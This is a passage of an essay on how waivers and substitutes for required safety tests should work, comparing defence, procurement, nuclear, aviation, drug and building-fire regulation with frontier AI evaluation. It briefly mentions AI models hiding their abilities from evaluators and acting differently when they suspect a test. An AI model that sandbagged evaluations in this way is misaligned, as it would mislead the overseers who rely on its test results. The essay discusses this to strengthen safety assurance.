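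Congress has tried to counter the cuts by requiring the Secretary, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees argue that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement and ask it to reverse the cuts. The live-fire law's waiver conditions have not changed since the cuts, but fewer people are available to check whether programmes meet them.

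### Waivers in ordinary purchasing

Most government purchases are more routine than fighter aircraft, and the contracting officer, the official who signs the contract, can waive a test without involving Congress. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, and this account follows its long-standing text.

Subpart 9.3 covers first article testing, in which the government tests an early sample of a product before the supplier makes the rest. Before requiring this test, the contracting officer must consider its cost, the time it would take, the risk of going without it, and whether a cheaper method would give the same assurance. The government may waive the test if it has already accepted identical or similar goods from the supplier.

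Here the supplier's record substitutes for the test as evidence. If a company has delivered 10,000 satisfactory tent poles, testing the first pole of the next order is probably a waste of time. But the record can become unreliable. The regulation suggests that a first article test may be appropriate after a change in the manufacturing process, a long break in production, or problems with an earlier batch in use.

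Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its policy of sometimes omitting uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The reasoning is weaker for AI because two models with similar average scores can still differ on the one task that matters, while tent poles from the same production line are nearly identical.

Unlike this kind of waiver, which is for an untested product, section 46.407 covers goods that the government already knows don't meet the contract. The contracting officer should normally reject them, or let the supplier repair or replace them if it can do so on schedule. Occasionally accepting them is better, for example when the government needs them urgently.

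Before a contracting officer accepts an item with a serious defect, the regulation calls for information about the defect, a recommendation with reasons, and advice from technical staff that the item is safe to use and will do its job. The office responsible for the technical requirements has to agree, and so does the agency's health official if health is involved. The contracting officer must then change the contract to reduce the price or get something else of value in return. Contracting officers also have to discourage suppliers from repeatedly offering defective goods, because suppliers could otherwise treat the discount as a normal cost of doing business.

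A price cut makes sense when the buyer bears the loss. If the government orders waterproof jackets and gets water-resistant ones, it should pay less because they are worth less. This reasoning doesn't apply to dangers that fall on other people. An AI company could offer its customers a discount on a model it hadn't tested for biological risks, but the discount would do nothing for the people a biological weapon might kill. The part of the regulation worth borrowing is that it addresses safety before price.

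### Permissions that run out

American nuclear plants have to test their safety equipment at set intervals. For example, operators might start an emergency diesel generator once a month to check that it would work in a power cut. Sometimes they discover that they have missed a test. Treating the generator as broken from that moment could force them to shut down the reactor, even though the generator is very probably fine. A hurried shutdown also carries some risk.

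Under Surveillance Requirement 3.0.3 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard technical specifications, operators who discover that they missed a test have up to 24 hours to run it, or up to the normal interval between tests if that is longer. For a monthly test, they could have about a month. Operators who need more than 24 hours must evaluate and manage the risk of the delay. If they run out of time, or if the equipment fails the test, they must immediately declare that the plant doesn't meet the requirement and take the steps specified for that situation.

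The regulator approved this extension and its limits in advance, so the plant's staff can use it when they need it without applying. This is quick, and it keeps the people who missed the test from setting their own terms. Under the Commission's explanatory notes, operators should run the test at the first reasonable opportunity and not use the extra time as a convenience.

The rule is reasonable because the equipment has usually passed the same test many times before. It would suit an AI developer that is late in repeating a test on a model already in use, if nothing important about the model has changed. It offers much less support for releasing a new model that has never passed the test.

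The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a different problem, a backlog of test reports awaiting review. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information generally need products whose cryptographic module, the part that does the encryption, has a government certificate. Private laboratories test the modules, and a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government reviews their reports. Because of the backlog, manufacturers faced long waits and agencies had trouble getting up-to-date products.

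NIST began issuing interim certificates for cryptographic modules after a shorter review. Laboratories still tested the modules, but NIST did less checking of their results. Interim certificates last two years, compared with five for ordinary ones. The shorter term is a sensible response to weaker evidence because, if the review misses a flaw, the module has to be reviewed again after two years instead of five.

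The manufacturers had also paid for the tests and handed in the results on time, so it would have been harsh to keep them waiting because the government was short of reviewers.

### The Challenger waivers

NASA's space shuttle had two booster rockets, built in sections, with pairs of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. In June 1985, engineers examined a joint in the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had not sealed, and the gas had also eroded the second, the backup.

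In July, NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal flag for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed it on all later flights. He could also waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. The next flight was the shuttle Challenger's, on January 28, 1986. A booster joint with a similar pair of O-rings failed soon after launch, and all seven people on board died.

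The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found in its 1986 report that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the six waivers. NASA had no system that required every level of management to consider such constraints and waivers. The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have compromised flight safety.

Waiving a required test could easily go wrong in the same way as waiving the launch constraint did. Every flight that landed safely made the next waiver look more reasonable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which people relax because "we got away with it last time". Six successes are much weaker evidence than they seem. Even if each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be a 53% chance that all six would land safely.

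The same problem could arise when developers release AI models without a required evaluation. A developer might skip a test for one model, see no disaster, and cite that as a reason to skip the test for the next. But the next model is usually more capable, so the earlier release is even weaker evidence of its safety than one shuttle flight was of another's.

NASA had also issued a waiver for the joints between the booster sections. Its rules required a backup, but in 1982 it decided that it couldn't rely on the second O-ring in these joints to provide one. Officials at headquarters waived the rule in March 1983. Approval from more senior officials did not help much here, because the waiver let NASA keep flying the shuttle without first fixing the joint.

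### Who should approve a waiver, and for how long

The person who approves a waiver, like the person who checks that the test can't be run, should not gain from skipping the test. Mulloy was badly placed to judge, however honest he was, because he was responsible both for the boosters and for deciding whether a booster problem should stop a launch. The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA set a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, and create a safety office whose head would report directly to the agency's top official.

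A separate approver who doesn't understand the product will just sign what the engineers send. To prevent this, federal purchasing rules require the contracting officer to get technical staff to agree before accepting seriously defective goods. An AI developer could give the decision to a board committee or a senior official outside the product team, and require written advice from the evaluators who tried to run the missing test. The approver would be about as independent of the product team as the Secretary of Defense is of a programme office, because everyone involved would still belong to the organisation that wants the product.

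That is why the notice to Congress matters. It goes to people who can act on a bad waiver, and they receive it before development begins. The closest equivalent for AI would be telling a regulator before a release. Where no regulator has the power to respond, a public notice is better than nothing, though the model may already be released by the time readers object.

The approver should also have to write down a finding about the specific test being skipped. "The test is too expensive" is a poor finding, as the F-22 letter shows. A better one would state what the test would probably reveal, what it would cost, and why the same effort would teach us more elsewhere. The alternative plan should name the substitute tests and who will pay for them, observe them and receive the results. Unless the approver makes these tests a condition of going ahead, a busy team will be tempted to put them off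 indefinitely.

A waiver needs a deadline for requesting it and a date on which it ends. The live-fire law sets a deadline for requests but no fixed end date. Instead, it requires a programme to test again, or seek another waiver, after an upgrade that is likely to significantly affect the system's survivability. The National Research Council thought that a major change in the F-22's mission would presumably trigger this requirement. The F-22's designers had expected it to fight other aircraft at a distance, and attacking targets on the ground could expose it to much more fire.

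AI models change in comparable ways, and faster. As described above, Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best result on the kernel task when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold. A waiver for an AI model should therefore cover a particular version with particular tools and safeguards, and end when any of these changes in a way that could matter. It should also end when the missing test becomes available, or after a fixed period at the latest. Two years may be fine for a cryptographic module, which does much the same thing every day, but a few months seems more sensible for a frontier model because users keep finding new ways to get more out of it.

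Renewing a waiver should be harder than getting the first one. The approver should ask what the developer has done since the last waiver to make the test possible, and should not accept the absence of a disaster as grounds for renewal. Sending each renewal to someone more senior would also help, since a sixth waiver in a row would then need approval from the top of the organisation.

An end date on a waiver is useful only if someone has to act when it arrives. At a nuclear plant, the operators must then take the prescribed steps, which can include shutting down the reactor. An AI company can do something similar with a model that runs on its own computers, by restricting access or adding safeguards until the test is done. It can't do this with a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have a copy. A temporary waiver for such a model is in practice permanent, and the approver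 should judge the request on that basis.

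## What can stand in for the missing test

A waiver that requires a plan for replacing the test is only as good as the replacement. The live-fire law allows testers to shoot at parts of an aircraft instead of the whole. Regulators of medicines, airliners and tall buildings have also accepted substitutes, and some have worked much better than others.

### Medicines that researchers cannot test on patients

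Inhaled anthrax has historically killed about 90% of the people who caught it. Natural cases are too rare for a normal trial of a new treatment, so researchers would have to infect healthy volunteers and give some of them a placebo.

The US Army had the same problem in the 1980s with pyridostigmine, a pill it hoped would protect soldiers from the nerve gas soman. In 1988, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Army that the FDA had no way to approve a drug based on animal results (Aebersold, 2011, *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*). Soldiers in the Gulf War still took the pill under orders, as an experimental drug, after the FDA waived the usual requirement for their consent.

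FDA officials disagreed about how much to rely on animal results. Paul Leber, who ran the division responsible for the pill, thought it imprudent to conclude that a drug would work in people because it worked in animals. Robert Temple, who ran one of FDA's drug evaluation offices, thought animal results could sometimes be enough if measurements in people supported them, though he agreed that the Army's evidence was not enough.

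FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), usually called the Animal Rule, is closer to Temple's position. Sections 314.600 to 314.650 of FDA's regulations cover drugs, and a nearly identical set covers biological products such as antibodies. A company can use the rule only for products against lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances, and only if a human trial would be unethical, a study after a real exposure has not been feasible, and no other route to approval is open. FDA's reviewers make the final decision on whether a human trial would be unethical.

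One of the four conditions for the animal evidence is that scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it. The FDA doesn't require this for ordinary drugs, and it points out that quinine and the smallpox vaccine worked before anyone accepted that germs cause disease. A trial in patients can show that a drug works even if no one knows why, but we need to know why before we can apply an animal result to people.

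The drug must also work in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, unless researchers already know that a single species predicts the human response well. FDA wrote that there are "countless examples" of treatments that helped animals and then failed in people. Repeating a study in more rabbits could confirm that the drug works in rabbits, but it would not show whether people respond the same way.

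The outcome researchers measure in the animals must be clearly related to the benefit sought in humans, usually survival. There must also be enough data from animals and humans to choose a dose that should work in humans.

The rule replaces only the human trials that test whether a drug works. Companies must still test its safety in people, which they can usually do with healthy volunteers. They must also study patients if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical, and submit a plan for that study with their application. FDA can restrict who may supply the drug, and can withdraw approval if the later study fails to confirm a benefit or the company doesn't carry it out diligently. Patients must be told, before they take the drug if possible, that the evidence that it works came only from animals.

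### How raxibacumab met the conditions

Raxibacumab, which the FDA approved in December 2012, is an antibody against anthrax. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but don't neutralize the toxin already in the blood. The antibody binds to part of the toxin and keeps it from entering cells.

FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's official label, gives the survival figures. Researchers made animals inhale 200 times the dose of spores that normally kills half of them, then treated them at the first signs of disease.

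| Study | Survived with the approved dose | Survived with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 9 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Rabbits, first study | 8 of 18 | 0 of 17 |
| Rabbits, second study | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Researchers chose the human dose by giving the drug to healthy volunteers and measuring how much reached their blood. At the same dose per kilogram, people had at least as much of the drug in their blood as the animals did. The safety trials included 326 volunteers.

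FDA also wanted to know whether the antibody added anything to antibiotics, which any patient would get anyway. This was hard to show because antibiotics alone, given early, saved 95% to 100% of the animals. So researchers waited 84 hours before treating a group of rabbits, and by then more than half had died. Of the remaining rabbits, 32 of 39 survived with both drugs (82%) and 24 of 37 with the antibiotic alone (65%). If the antibody added nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

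*Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* (Tsai and Morris, 2015) reports that FDA's outside advisers nevertheless voted overwhelmingly that the combination would help patients. It also reports that FDA's questions about the combination, and about brain damage in treated animals that died, added two years and over $10 million to the work. Tsai worked for the government agency that supported the drug's later development.

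There is strong evidence that raxibacumab works by itself in animals, but weaker evidence that adding it to antibiotics helps. *A Review of the Efficacy of FDA-Approved B. anthracis Anti-Toxin Agents* found no significant improvement in rabbits or monkeys that also got antibiotics early. The manufacturer plans to follow patients who receive the drug, but there are few of them. According to *Development of Effective Medical Countermeasures Against the Main Biowarfare Agents*, as of 2024 doctors had given only one of the three approved anthrax antitoxins to a group of infected people, and it wasn't raxibacumab.

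Under FDA's Animal Rule, the law still requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, but FDA accepts more doubt than it would after a human trial. FDA called the rule a "significant departure from ordinary practice". The alternative was to have no approved drug, or to give people experimental ones in an emergency. Companies haven't found the rule an easy route to approval. FDA approved only two drugs under it in the first nine years, both already on sale for other uses. The list in FDA's *Animal Rule Information* has since grown to 19 entries.

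### Emptying an airliner in 90 seconds

Before an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats can enter service in the United States, its manufacturer must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds. Normally the manufacturer fills the aircraft with volunteers, turns off the lights and blocks at least half of the exits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can skip this demonstration if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that analysis and testing together will provide "data equivalent to" a real demonstration.

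The full evacuation test is dangerous. In October 1991 Douglas Aircraft was testing its MD-11 in Long Beach, California, with more than 400 people on board. Dorothy Myles, a local resident whom the company paid $49 for the day, fell while leaving the aircraft and was paralysed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the industry had run about 1,000 evacuation tests since the 1960s, with hundreds of injuries but none as serious as those at Douglas.

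The FAA then supported safer tests, which some experts criticised as unrealistic. Anthony Broderick, a senior FAA official, denied that this relaxed the safety standard. "It is the realism, chaos and confusion that we don't want to simulate," he said. His defence is awkward because chaos and confusion are much of what slows a real evacuation.

A better defence is that the FAA had a lot of data about how people leave aircraft. In *An FAA Analysis of Aircraft Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations*, Barthelmess examined 89 full-scale demonstrations. Passengers tended to form a continuous line at each exit, and with rare exceptions they went through a given type of exit at about the same rate on every aircraft. Seat spacing made no significant difference as long as the aisles and exits met the rules.

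An engineer can use this to predict the result for a new cabin. Suppose crews need 12 seconds to open a certain type of door and inflate its slide, and one person a second then goes through it (the numbers are invented). Each door will let out 78 people in 90 seconds, so an aircraft with four usable doors should pass with 300 people aboard and fail with 350. The manufacturer can test the door and the slide separately, with far fewer people at risk.

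But the calculation works only for doors and cabins like the ones in the earlier tests. The original 1967 rule let manufacturers rely on analysis for a new seating layout or up to 5% more passengers. Later versions removed this fixed limit and left more to the FAA's judgement. The FAA (1989) still required any analysis to show that people could get out within 90 seconds.

The FAA (1981) also stopped requiring airlines to repeat the whole evacuation to show that their own crews could manage it. An airline could instead rely on an earlier full test of the aircraft and show only that a randomly chosen crew could get the exits ready within 15 seconds. That limit was shorter than the average time crews had taken for this step in past full tests.

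Sometimes there is too little to extrapolate from. The Airbus A380 has two full passenger decks, and Airbus put it through the full evacuation test in March 2006. *Over in a Flash* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that 873 people got out in 78 seconds. But Airbus had checked the volunteers' agility beforehand, which the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* considers a reasonable way to protect them but unlike a normal flight. The full test is itself a substitute for a crash, so it's unfair to compare its replacement with a perfect test.

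The 90-second limit has stayed the same throughout. The evidence is probably now less likely to reveal unexpected problems, such as passengers from two aisles blocking each other, but for small changes to familiar aircraft that seems a reasonable trade-off to avoid the risk of paralysing volunteers.

### Cladding in England

English building regulations require the outer walls of a tall building to resist the spread of fire. One way to show that a wall met this requirement was to build a section about three storeys high, light a large wood fire at the bottom and measure the temperature further up. The section included every part of the wall because panels, insulation and cavities affect each other in a fire.

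Builders could also commission an "assessment in lieu of a test", often called a desktop study. A consultant would compare the planned wall with walls that had been through the fire test and give an opinion on whether the new one would pass. In 2014, building inspectors issued guidance accepting such studies for walls that nobody had tested.

On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The tower's new cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry found in 2019 that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, and that the walls had not met the regulations. The fire led people to scrutinize how the industry was using old test results, but it isn't an example of a desktop study that gave the wrong answer, because Grenfell's own cladding doesn't seem to have had one.

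The inquiry's final report, in 2024, described companies claiming far more than those results could support. Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, had claimed since 2005 that its product was suitable for any building above 18 metres because it had been part of one wall that passed the test. The inquiry found that this claim was false, because a result applies only to the wall tested, and that Kingspan knew it was false. Celotex, which made most of Grenfell's insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to its test wall and did not mention them in its marketing.

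Tests that the government commissioned after the fire showed that an honest study could also go badly wrong. A panel with a fire-retardant core passed with stone wool insulation behind it but failed with either of two plastic foams. A consultant who had seen only the successful test could easily have concluded that the panel was safe.

The government restricted desktop studies from early 2019. Assessors should now follow a recognised standard for extending test results, set out the tests they rely on, and have suitable expertise, for example by working for an accredited fire laboratory. The government had already gone further for new blocks of flats above 18 metres, banning most combustible materials from their outer walls in December 2018. The ban leaves much less need for desktop studies of how combustible panels would burn on those buildings.

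England's legal requirement on the spread of fire was the same before these changes, but actual protection had fallen below it. Builders, consultants and inspectors had lowered protection without deciding to, by accepting a series of weak arguments, each for a single building or product.

### What separates sound substitutes from unsound ones

Four conditions seem to explain the difference. Using expert judgement and applying old results to new cases don't explain it, because all three fields did both.

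Somebody must be able to explain the causal link that makes the substitute result predict the real one. For example, the anthrax toxin harms monkeys and people in much the same way, and passengers evacuating any aircraft line up at a door. With cladding, experts did not know well enough how a change in one layer would affect the whole wall.

**More than one independent line of evidence can stand in for the missing test.** If two checks each miss one dangerous product in five, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in 25. If they share a flaw, both may still miss one in five. Rabbits and monkeys are different enough for tests on them to count as two checks, and the human blood measurements added a third. Ten desktop studies that rely on the same fire test count as one line of evidence.

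**Limits on extrapolation.** The original 5% limit on extra passengers was crude, but it stopped manufacturers from using one test to justify a much larger aircraft. Kingspan, by contrast, used a test of one wall to justify putting its insulation on any tall building in the country. A limit is most useful if the regulator sets it before anyone knows which products will need it.

One possible substitute for the missing test is a review by someone the applicant doesn't choose. In the United States, a drug company can't choose a more lenient regulator than the FDA. In England, developers could choose either the local authority or private inspectors, who competed for their business, to check their buildings. The Grenfell inquiry concluded that commercial pressure conflicted with the inspectors' duty to the public. Since October 2023, a national regulator has checked the plans for high-rise residential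 buildings in England, and developers can't choose another.

A substitute that meets all four conditions can still give the wrong answer, and the evidence for raxibacumab may yet prove wrong about how the drug works when doctors use it alongside antibiotics. FDA therefore requires later studies of patients and requires that they be told about the missing test.

### Safety cases

AI developers usually have several partial substitutes for a missing test and need a way to combine them. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

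A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model with these safeguards will not noticeably increase the risk of a biological attack". The developer breaks this into smaller claims, for example that novices can't use the model to complete a certain laboratory step, or that the filters stop nearly everyone who tries to use it that way, and lists the evidence for each. If a test can't be run, readers can see which claims depended on it and what evidence remains for them.

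In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. Most company policies focus on the decision to release a model, which may be too late. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a powerful model with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

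A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier versions or smaller models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

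Presenting weak evidence in a safety case does not make it stronger. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

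### Testing the substitutes that AI developers use

Applying the four conditions to AI models is reasoning by analogy, because none of them comes from a rule about AI. The results differ from one substitute to another.

Developers often replace a dangerous or lengthy task with an easier one. This substitution works well if the harm requires the easier skill. Someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish can't grow a virus in them, so if a model is no help with cell culture, that is some reassurance about viruses. If it does help, we learn little about the harder steps. The substitution fails if someone could cause the harm without the easier skill.

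A low score may also mean that the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum.

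This is probably too pessimistic about misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out some misuse if they were better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. For example, evaluators could use a version without safety training or train the model on the dangerous task. Giving evaluators such an advantage on an easier task resembles the 15-second limit for airline crews, since the test is stricter than the situation it stands for. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. It also doesn't help against a model that hides its abilities.

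When a developer cannot test a model, it might test a smaller one thoroughly, find no dangerous ability, and argue that the somewhat larger model will be safe too. This works only if a measurable warning sign appears before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for the next round of testing to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart think developers have poor grounds for assuming either condition will hold. The gap may be shorter than expected, or the same improvement in training may produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability at once.

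Two small models from the same company also make poor independent evidence, because they were probably trained on much the same data with much the same methods.

The developer can check part of the argument. Before training the larger model, it can use the smaller ones to predict the larger one's scores on tests that still work, and write the predictions down. If they turn out badly wrong, it shouldn't trust the same method on the ability it can't test. If they are accurate, it can extrapolate a short distance, such as from a tested model to a lightly retrained version of it. Extrapolating to a new model that used ten times as much computing is harder to justify.

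Expert opinion is the substitute most like a desktop study. It is stronger evidence when the experts have watched the model do similar work, and when their earlier predictions can be checked. Anthropic's survey of its staff had the first advantage, since the respondents worked with the model. But colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other every day tend to make the same mistakes, so a survey of them provides far fewer independent judgments than it has respondents. They also work for the company that wants to release the model. A developer could also ask outside specialists, have them answer separately before any discussion, and publish the range of answers along with the average.

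Experience in deployment has the best causal link because it concerns real users and real harm, but it reveals little about rare disasters until one happens. If n independent attempts cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So if 300 people had tried to use a model for an attack and all had failed, the next person's chance of success could still be about 1%. The developer usually doesn't know how many people have tried.

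Deployment evidence also arrives after the decision it would have informed, so it suits the role that patient studies have under the Animal Rule, confirming or overturning an approval that rested on other evidence. The developer has to monitor for misuse, because misuse that goes unnoticed looks the same as safety. If the developer removes a filter or gives the model new tools, it has to start collecting evidence from the beginning.

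AI developers are furthest from meeting the condition on reviewers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies said in their earliest policies that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Some developers have since let outsiders in, but they still choose the outsiders and can stop inviting them. Until a regulator assigns the reviewer, a developer could at least name one before training starts and agree not to replace it because of an unwelcome answer. The reviewer would then have less reason to fear losing the next job over a refusal.

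## How the pass mark should move when the evidence is weaker

A developer that replaces a good safety test with a weaker one should usually require a better result to pass. When a test makes bigger errors, dangerous products are more likely to pass at the same mark, so the developer has to raise the mark to keep people as safe as before. Lowering it to make up for the test's flaws, as a teacher might after a badly written exam, would increase the risk further.

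### Guard bands

Factories deal with this problem every day because no measuring instrument is exact. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, describes the usual method. An inspector uses two limits, one for the true value of a property and a stricter one for the measured value. The gap between them is called the guard band.

Without a guard band, an item that measures exactly on the limit has about an even chance of being over it. The inspector can reduce that chance by moving the pass mark back from the danger line:

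pass mark = danger line − z × measurement uncertainty

The measurement uncertainty is the typical size of the error (its standard deviation). The multiplier z sets the confidence, with 1.28 giving 90%, 1.645 giving 95% and 2.33 giving 99%, if the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector knew little about the item beforehand.

Suppose an AI developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can do 50% of the tasks in some field (the AI figures here and below are invented for illustration). Its test has an uncertainty of 3 percentage points, so at 95% confidence the pass mark is 50 − 1.645 × 3, or about 45%. Then most of the questions leak online, and the remaining ones give an uncertainty of 8 points. The pass mark should now be 50 − 1.645 × 8, or about 37%. A model that scores 40% would have passed before and now fails, even though there is no new evidence that it is dangerous.

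Losing questions could easily make a score much less certain. When a model gets about half the questions right, the standard error of its score is about 3 percentage points on a test of 280 questions and about 8 on a test of 40.

If the developer left the mark at 45%, a model that scored exactly 45% would have a 27% chance of being over the danger line, compared with 5% before.

A stricter mark stops more harmless products. In an example from OIML, 10 of every 100 resistors a factory makes are outside the specification. The factory measures them all and applies a small guard band, which catches 9 of the 10 bad resistors but also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones. The share of bad resistors falls from 10% to about 1% among those shipped, but nearly half of the rejected ones were fine. That is acceptable for resistors, but the choice is much harder when the rejected item is an AI model that took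 months to train. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

The guard band can be too small if the developer doesn't know the uncertainty very well. A laboratory in the guide tests livestock for a banned steroid and has estimated its error from only ten samples, so it multiplies that estimate by 1.83 instead of 1.645. An AI developer that has run its test only a few times should make a similar correction.

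The more serious problem is that a guard band protects only against errors that scatter in both directions. The guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected for any known error that always goes the same way. If evaluators use poor tools, or the model hides its ability, every run will give too low a score, and repeating the test will make the scores look precise without making them more accurate. A developer that thinks better tools would add 15 points should subtract 15 from the pass mark before applying the guard band, which lowers the pass mark in the example from 37% to about 22%. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, so the correction can be far larger than the guard band.

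If the uncertainty is more than about 30 points, the formula gives a pass mark below zero, which no model can meet. The developer then needs different evidence, or it can treat the model as over the safety threshold.

### Too few clean trials

Some tests count failures instead of producing a score. For example, a developer might send dangerous requests to a model and count how many get past its filter, aiming to show that fewer than 1 in 100 do.

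If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the filter blocks n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants this chance to be so small that a filter with failure rate p would probably have slipped at least once. For a confidence of C, the number of clean trials it needs is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 95% and p at 1%, this comes to 299 trials, in line with the 3/n rule of thumb. If the developer has time for only 60 and the filter blocks them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 4.9%, but only 45% confident that it is below 1%.

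The pass mark again gets stricter as the evidence shrinks. A developer that can run 473 trials may allow one failure and still have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With 299 trials, it can't allow any. With fewer than 299, even zero failures isn't enough for that confidence, so the developer has to run more trials or say that it can support only a weaker claim.

If request number 250 gets through and an engineer changes the filter, the cautious course is to start counting again from zero, because the new filter may have a hole that the old one lacked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only way to trust the fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure.

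The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, so a filter that blocks 99% of a varied sample could still fail every time against someone who finds a wording that works and keeps using it.

### A test that misses more

The substitute described earlier flags 70 of every 100 dangerous models, while the old test flagged 95. We can use Bayes' rule, which combines what we believed before a test with its result, to calculate how much less a pass on the substitute should reassure us.

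Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. The old test and the weaker one both pass 90% of the 900 harmless models, or 810. The old test also passes 5 dangerous models, so a model that passes has a 5 in 815 (0.6%) chance of being dangerous. The weaker test passes 30 dangerous models, which raises that chance to 30 in 840 (3.6%), almost six times as high.

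The developer could get back to 0.6% by making the weaker test's pass mark stricter, but many more harmless models would then fail. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the scores of harmless and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width.

| | Old test | Weaker test, same false alarms | Weaker test, stricter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | 5 | 30 | 2 or 3 |
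| Harmless models that pass, out of 900 | 810 | 810 | about 390 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

More than half of the harmless models now fail. A developer in this position will probably do better by adding tests than by making the pass mark on one weak test even stricter. If a model had to pass three tests, each as weak as this one but with unrelated errors, about 3 dangerous and 656 harmless models would pass. The remaining risk would be 0.4%, and far fewer harmless models would fail.

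Mistakes are rarely unrelated, though. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Tests of AI models may well have the same weakness. A model that does badly on one test because it suspects it is being evaluated could do badly on the other two for the same reason.

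The answer also depends on the 10% chance of danger we started with. If the next model is more capable and that chance is 30%, a pass on the old test leaves a 2.3% chance of danger, and a pass on the weaker one leaves 12.5%. So a developer may need a stricter mark for each new generation even if the test hasn't changed.

### Targets that no test can reach

Sometimes the underlying standard is so demanding that even a perfect result on a practical test gives almost no evidence that a system meets it. Aircraft software is the best-known example.

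Civil aviation's usual target for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser target for each would lead to many crashes.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

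Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If we know only that a program has run for some time without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. To be even about 50% confident that it will run for another billion hours, we would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. A shorter test can support that claim only if we already largely believed it.

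By the formula for clean trials, 10,000 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 10,000 hours. That limit is 300,000 times the target, so no pass mark for a test of this length could show that the target is met.

Extrapolating from a program's improvement during debugging may not help much, because engineers tend to find the frequent faults first, so progress slows down. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one set of data, from a command and control system, in which almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from another program and extended it to the required reliability, and on that trend finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

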